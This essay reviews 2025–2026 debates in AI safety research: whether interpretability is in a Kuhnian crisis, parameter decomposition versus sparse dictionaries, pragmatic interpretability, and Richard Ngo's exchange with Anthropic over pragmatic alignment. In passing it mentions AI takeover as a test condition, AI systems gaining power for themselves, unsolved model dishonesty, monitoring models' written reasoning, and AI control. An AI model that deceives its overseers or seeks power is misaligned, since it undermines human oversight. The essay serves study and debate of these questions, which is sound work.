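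In early 2025 Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse dictionaries helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detectors' training data. They compared detectors built from dictionary entries with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's raw activity. The linear probes did better, and training dictionaries specially on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave dictionary research a lower priority, and Sharkey thought the team's report of these results finally made many people lose patience with dictionaries.

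A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, while a dictionary may reveal something nobody thought to look for. Dictionaries could therefore still be useful for discovery, even though they did worse than probes at detection. The team's decision is stronger evidence of a crisis than the result, because these researchers had put a lot of work into dictionaries and had good reason to find a use for them.

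Sharkey is a less independent witness because he was developing a rival method and set out Kuhn's stages before fitting the field to them. He describes the crisis as a feeling he had in the last few months, and says some researchers remain committed to dictionaries and continue to do good work with them. Researchers in the field were openly discontented and debating fundamentals, but nobody had measured how widespread the discontent and debate were.

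### A candidate successor

The rival method is parameter decomposition. A network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns one pattern of activity into the next. Sparse dictionaries analyse the activity, while parameter decomposition splits the parameters, $\theta$, into components that add up to the original:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_k$$

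There are infinitely many ways to divide a network into components. Sharkey's group looks for a division in which each component is as simple as possible and the network needs as few of them as possible for any given input. The group calls these components mechanisms. If one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the network's answer to a question about French grammar.

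In theory, this would deal with most of the anomalies. A feature becomes whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. A mechanism can extend across several layers because the method considers the parameters of all layers together. There is also less room for endless splitting, because the components must add up to the same network, whereas a dictionary can have any number of entries.

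Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, could not see why this would be a new paradigm. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument as a case for "activation decomposition", which is more or less what researchers already do, and found that it still made sense. Sharkey replied that he had not called his method a new paradigm or even a third wave, and that it resembled the second wave because he had designed it to solve the second wave's problems. Successful replacements often keep much of the old framework, so Shai's objection doesn't rule out a paradigm replacement, but it suggests that this one would be modest.

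Other readers questioned whether the theoretical solutions would work. One pointed out that the components would still add up exactly if researchers explained ten of them and left everything else in an eleventh that they did not understand. Sharkey's post allows for this case but describes the components as not yet minimal or simple, which seems to rename the problem. Another reader asked what happens if many mechanisms need the same parameters at full strength. In the worst case, the method might return a single component, the original network.

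These are questions for experiments, and in June 2025 the experiments were at an early stage. Sharkey said that existing versions of the method were not robust or scalable enough to prove the point. A follow-up paper from his group that month introduced a more stable version, but the tests still used small networks. New paradigms often start with results this limited, as do most ideas that fail, so it was too early to judge whether this was a new paradigm.

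Sharkey's own conditions for a third wave also included a new scientific consensus, and a year later there was little sign of one. In 2026 the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team wrote that many interpretability researchers considered their field unhealthy and much of its progress illusory. That sounds more like a continuing crisis than a new period of normal science.

### Bad paradigm or no paradigm

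Daniel Tan, who also works on interpretability, suggested saying that the field lacks good paradigms instead of calling it "pre-paradigmatic". The alignment researcher who writes as TsviBT thought a proper word was needed for areas with no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, because people can coordinate around a shared word. Tan asked what the word would add. TsviBT answered that such areas share features that affect how people should do research in them.

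This is a reasonable hope, but calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" is a poor way to pursue it. A newcomer may conclude that there is no established method to learn, when interpretability has had several. Telling newcomers that the methods are bad is more useful, because they will want to know what is wrong with them. When Shai asked whether the question made any practical difference, Sharkey doubted that it did. He thought more familiarity with neuroscience might once have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

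Another commenter complained that Sharkey's history left out explainable AI, an older area in which researchers had already found fundamental weaknesses in similar methods. The commenter was not surprised by the disappointing results from dictionaries, and asked why researchers who call their work "mechanistic" ignore most of what others publish on the same questions. If the complaint is accurate, two groups have been studying how to explain neural networks without using each other's results. That would be fragmentation, which a third wave of mechanistic interpretability would not end.

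### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025 the Google DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, proposed a different response to the crisis. It had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a concrete safety problem, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on a task. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied that the older goal of fully understanding networks was still worth pursuing.

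A similar disagreement came up in the discussion below Ngo's 2026 essay *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team argued that practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real. Ngo answered that asking whether a method works yields very little information. He preferred researchers who try to explain something surprising. He admired Olah's early work on circuits (groups of connected neurons that carry out a computation) more than the later work on dictionaries.

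Each side has a point about a different kind of error. Without a practical test, researchers can spend years on convincing but wrong explanations, and the comparison with linear probes shows that such a test can catch a problem. But a test based on today's tasks favours methods that are already mature. Parameter decomposition would have failed almost any practical comparison in 2025, including one with the dictionaries it was meant to improve on.

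Pragmatic interpretability therefore competes with parameter decomposition for the position that dictionaries held. Parameter decomposition offers new objects to study but keeps the aim of explaining the network. The pragmatists will use old tools, including dictionaries where they help, but want to change what counts as a contribution. If each group recruits students and judges its work by its own standards, interpretability could end up with two lasting traditions instead of a third wave.

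### Ngo's "pragmatic alignment"

Ngo's claim concerns alignment as a whole. He describes an earlier period in which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to clear up basic confusions. In 2015 Nate Soares said their guiding question was what they still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. The researchers discouraged people from looking for direct links between this work and its possible applications.

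Ngo dates what he calls a "partial paradigm shift" to around the founding of OpenAI in 2015, when alignment started becoming more practical and experimental. The most influential arguments came from Paul Christiano, who thought people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AI and thought researchers could already begin to align it. He also expected AI to improve more gradually than MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had predicted. Ngo thinks events have proved Christiano right on both points.

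He calls the shift partial because he thinks it never produced a research strategy that its supporters could defend. Around 2018, the main hope was scalable oversight. In one proposal, researchers would combine many copies of an AI that imitates a person into a more capable system that was still safe. In another, AI systems would debate each other in front of a human judge. As a first step towards these methods, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

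Ngo argues that the field mostly stopped at this first step. RLHF was very good at making language models pleasant and useful to talk to, and OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built assistants with it. An early Anthropic paper described building a general-purpose assistant as tackling alignment directly, since researchers would then have something to align. Later work passed more of the checking to AI systems. According to Ngo, the field never developed principled methods for people to verify what an AI is doing.

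### How a standard can slip

The core of Ngo's argument is about justification. Most alignment researchers said they aimed to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities. Ngo thinks this standard was too loose to exclude much. In a reply to critics, he distinguishes research by how far it is from the hard problem:

- Work of type 1 tries to solve the hard parts of alignment directly.
- Work of type 2 aims to make more type 1 work possible.
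- Work of type 3 aims to make more type 2 work possible, and so on.

Suppose a theorist studies how a person could check the reasoning of a much more capable system. An engineer trains a model on human ratings so that the theorist's ideas can later be tested, and a third researcher builds a larger model to give the engineer something worth training. Each justification is plausible. But if everyone calls all three projects alignment research, the field can grow quickly while the theorist's problem gets no more attention than before. This can happen without anyone deliberately lowering the standard for what counts as alignment research, because each new project only has to resemble the one before it.

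Ngo's main example is the "overhang". If computing power builds up while AI methods stand still, a later discovery could use all of it at once and cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Some researchers concluded that faster progress now would mean smoother progress later. Ngo objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever ingredient of progress they wanted to work on, and assumed that some other ingredient would slow things down.

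A critic replied that Ngo had misunderstood the claim. The critic agreed that faster work now brings powerful AI sooner, but argued that it would arrive when less computing power is available, so progress could still be slower once systems become dangerous. That would give governments and researchers more time when they most need it. The argument is coherent, but it is hard to see what observation would refute it. This supports Ngo's more general complaint that the field should be suspicious of any justification that depends on comparisons with a history that did not happen.

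Some measurements support the worry about standards. *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, according to a comment one of its researchers left on Ngo's essay. The correlated benchmarks included ones for how well a model matches human preferences. A laboratory can improve its safety score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model.

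*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar pattern as good news. More capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written rules for their behaviour. But it adds that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and vulnerability to deliberate attacks remain unsolved. The correlation could mean that capable models really are safer, in which case general progress helps, or that the benchmarks mostly measure capability, in which case the field has lost a way of telling whether its own research makes any difference. Comparing equally capable models that had different safety training would help show which explanation is right.

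### The reply from Anthropic

In a reply to Ngo, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team acknowledges following much the same policy as Christiano did, and agrees that the policy would have to be abandoned if its results had been bad. But the team head disputes Ngo's idea of good science.

Researchers can't avoid every question about capabilities, because alignment and capabilities aren't naturally separate. Starting with RLHF was also sound practice, because if someone had tried AI debate first and it had worked, nobody would have known whether the debate itself had helped or just the human ratings it used. The reply also suggests that Ngo is too confident in his ability to recognise progress in fields where results are hard to check.

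It then lists ways in which things have gone better than they could have. Current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, at least roughly. They are also reasonably useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating another AI's behaviour. The reply credits part of this to past alignment work and to the decision to build AI from language models.

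Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck. He denies wanting to forbid questions about capabilities, and he praises several lines of experimental work, such as research on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training examples. He complains about engineers who ask only whether something will work in the short term.

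The two also disagree about what would show that the present strategy is succeeding. The reply from Anthropic describes a plan in which researchers build AI in successive generations, and each generation has to meet two conditions:

1. It does not take over.
2. It is useful enough, and honest enough, to help researchers make sure that the next generation meets both conditions.

Ngo objects that the first condition gives no reliable warning, because a strategy one generation from disaster can look just like one that works. He would rather ask whether AI systems are gaining power for themselves faster than people gain it by using them, though he admits that this is hard to define. Here the two sides come close to Kuhn's picture of competing paradigms, in which each side applies its own test. Still, they understood each other well enough to identify the disagreement, and they arranged to continue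 the discussion in person.

### Did the older work deserve to survive?

If pragmatic research displaced something valuable, someone should be able to say what it was. Ngo's main answer is agent foundations. He thinks it is making very important progress and could one day help align systems built from ordinary neural networks.

Readers of the first post in the series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, were sceptical. One had worked on agent foundations from early on and still loved it, but saw little connection with the AI systems that companies now build. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, and that studying human intelligence closely would be more relevant. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, though he admitted that some subjects stay messy. One of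 his supporters added that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find such a theory.

The most basic objection was that advancing capabilities may have been easier than advancing alignment. If so, the outcome Ngo describes doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, because there may have been no better route. Ngo has not shown that there was one, but his critics also can't show that conceptual work would have failed with more people working on it. Neglected approaches sometimes revive, as the cognitive approach to learning did.

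Ideas have also moved from alignment research into mainstream machine learning. Ngo (2026) argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the older alignment community's concepts turned out to describe language models better than those of mainstream machine learning. Machine learning researchers used to think of an AI's goal as a reward function, a formula that scores its actions, so the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language hardly made sense to them. "Situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are testing it, hardly made sense to them either, but both ideas are now standard.

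Ngo thinks machine learning researchers added these concepts without rethinking the rest of their framework, and that many could not explain why a model follows instructions. If so, the older community's vocabulary spread without its way of doing research. The models had changed and researchers needed words for what they were seeing, which explains this pattern better than fashion does, although the same pattern can be a sign of fashion.

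### Orthodoxies and solved problems

Leahey's question about an old regime is easier to answer for Sharkey's claim than for Ngo's. From about 2022, many people in mechanistic interpretability shared a method, a set of puzzles and a rough standard of success. This orthodoxy was small and short-lived, but Kuhn allowed for revolutions in communities of that size.

Conceptual alignment research was probably never an orthodoxy. MIRI supplied many of the field's concepts and fears, but no result that other groups accepted as a model for their own work. Even Ngo says that the aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities does not seem to have guided MIRI much. RLHF, however, has most of the features of an exemplar. It solved a pressing problem, it left much work to do, and researchers at three rival companies copied it. The pragmatic approach may therefore have been the first paradigm that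 much of the field shared, as Franklin's was for electricity, rather than a replacement for an earlier one.

The comparison with Franklin fails in one respect. The older electrical schools faded, but agent foundations has continued on a small scale as the rest of the field has grown.

Neither newcomer yet has a strong case based on the problems it has solved. Parameter decomposition could solve recognised anomalies, but it had not done so on large models when Sharkey wrote. Pragmatic alignment research has made models follow instructions, which matters, but nobody in the exchange between Ngo and the Anthropic researcher thought it had solved the problem of aligning systems far more capable than people.

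One modest exception concerns a follow-up to the original RLHF paper, in which researchers trained a model to summarise text. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who does not favour the pragmatic approach, had praised it, and another asked him why. He said the researchers had realised in advance that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had then measured how hard they could push it. Ngo called this surprising and said it should noticeably change his view. A result that both camps respect for the same reason is better evidence of shared standards than a shared vocabulary is.

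### Converts, recruits and money

Some of the pragmatists were converts. Christiano had written several papers on agent foundations before he developed his prosaic approach. Others seem to have changed their minds about the assumption that made experiments look inadequate, that people would have only one chance to get alignment right. Transformer reports that this expectation has been waning, although Yudkowsky still holds it. Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic, thinks safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models are so expensive to train and progress has been so smooth. An opponent can dispute these reasons, as one would hope in a paradigm replacement.

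Some researchers have also moved in the other direction. Ngo worked at two of the companies he criticises and says he came to value agent foundations only gradually, after starting with different research. But a few well-known converts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, which has grown mainly by recruiting new people.

The recruits' reasons are harder to establish, and some accounts of them sound like fashion. One commenter on Ngo's essay said that a respected organisation took up AI control (research on preventing harm from an AI even if it is misaligned) for reasons specific to its own situation. Junior researchers then copied it without understanding those reasons, and in the commenter's opinion many of them wasted their time. The commenter thought short grants made this worse by pushing people to start building on the third day, when they might have done better to spend six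 weeks reading. This is one person's impression, but it suggests a test: researchers who joined for good reasons should be able to say what result would make them leave.

Money almost certainly explains part of the change. In his February post, Ngo writes that most of the field's money and jobs are in the part associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He includes most safety teams at AI companies in this part, but thinks nearly all the important new concepts come from outside it. He mentions people who try to understand language models through the characters, or personas, they take on. Gao, commenting on the post, was not convinced this work had produced anything of value.

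Companies would have wanted some of this research even if nobody had feared an AI takeover. The head of Anthropic's oversight team pointed out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so progress on alignment will nearly always make AI easier to sell. Another commenter concluded that safety researchers should instead work on problems that customers don't notice, since companies will solve the visible ones anyway. A third replied that drawing attention to a visible problem still has value, because it can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution.

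Jan Kulveit gives an example of how incentives may have favored one kind of research over another. At a retreat in early 2023, his group in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thoughts. The group decided not to publish these ideas and worked instead on the theory of agents composed of other agents. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas about capabilities, it might have grown and its members might have become better known.

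This supports the view that pragmatic research spread partly because it offered paid work, though it doesn't show that the research was bad. German physiologists also went where the jobs were, and they made many discoveries there. Kulveit's group has had more funding since 2026 and is growing reasonably fast, which offers a chance to test the role of money. If conceptual groups attract and keep good researchers once they can pay them, a shortage of money probably held this kind of work back. If newcomers still prefer experiments when the salaries are similar, they may find experiments more convincing.
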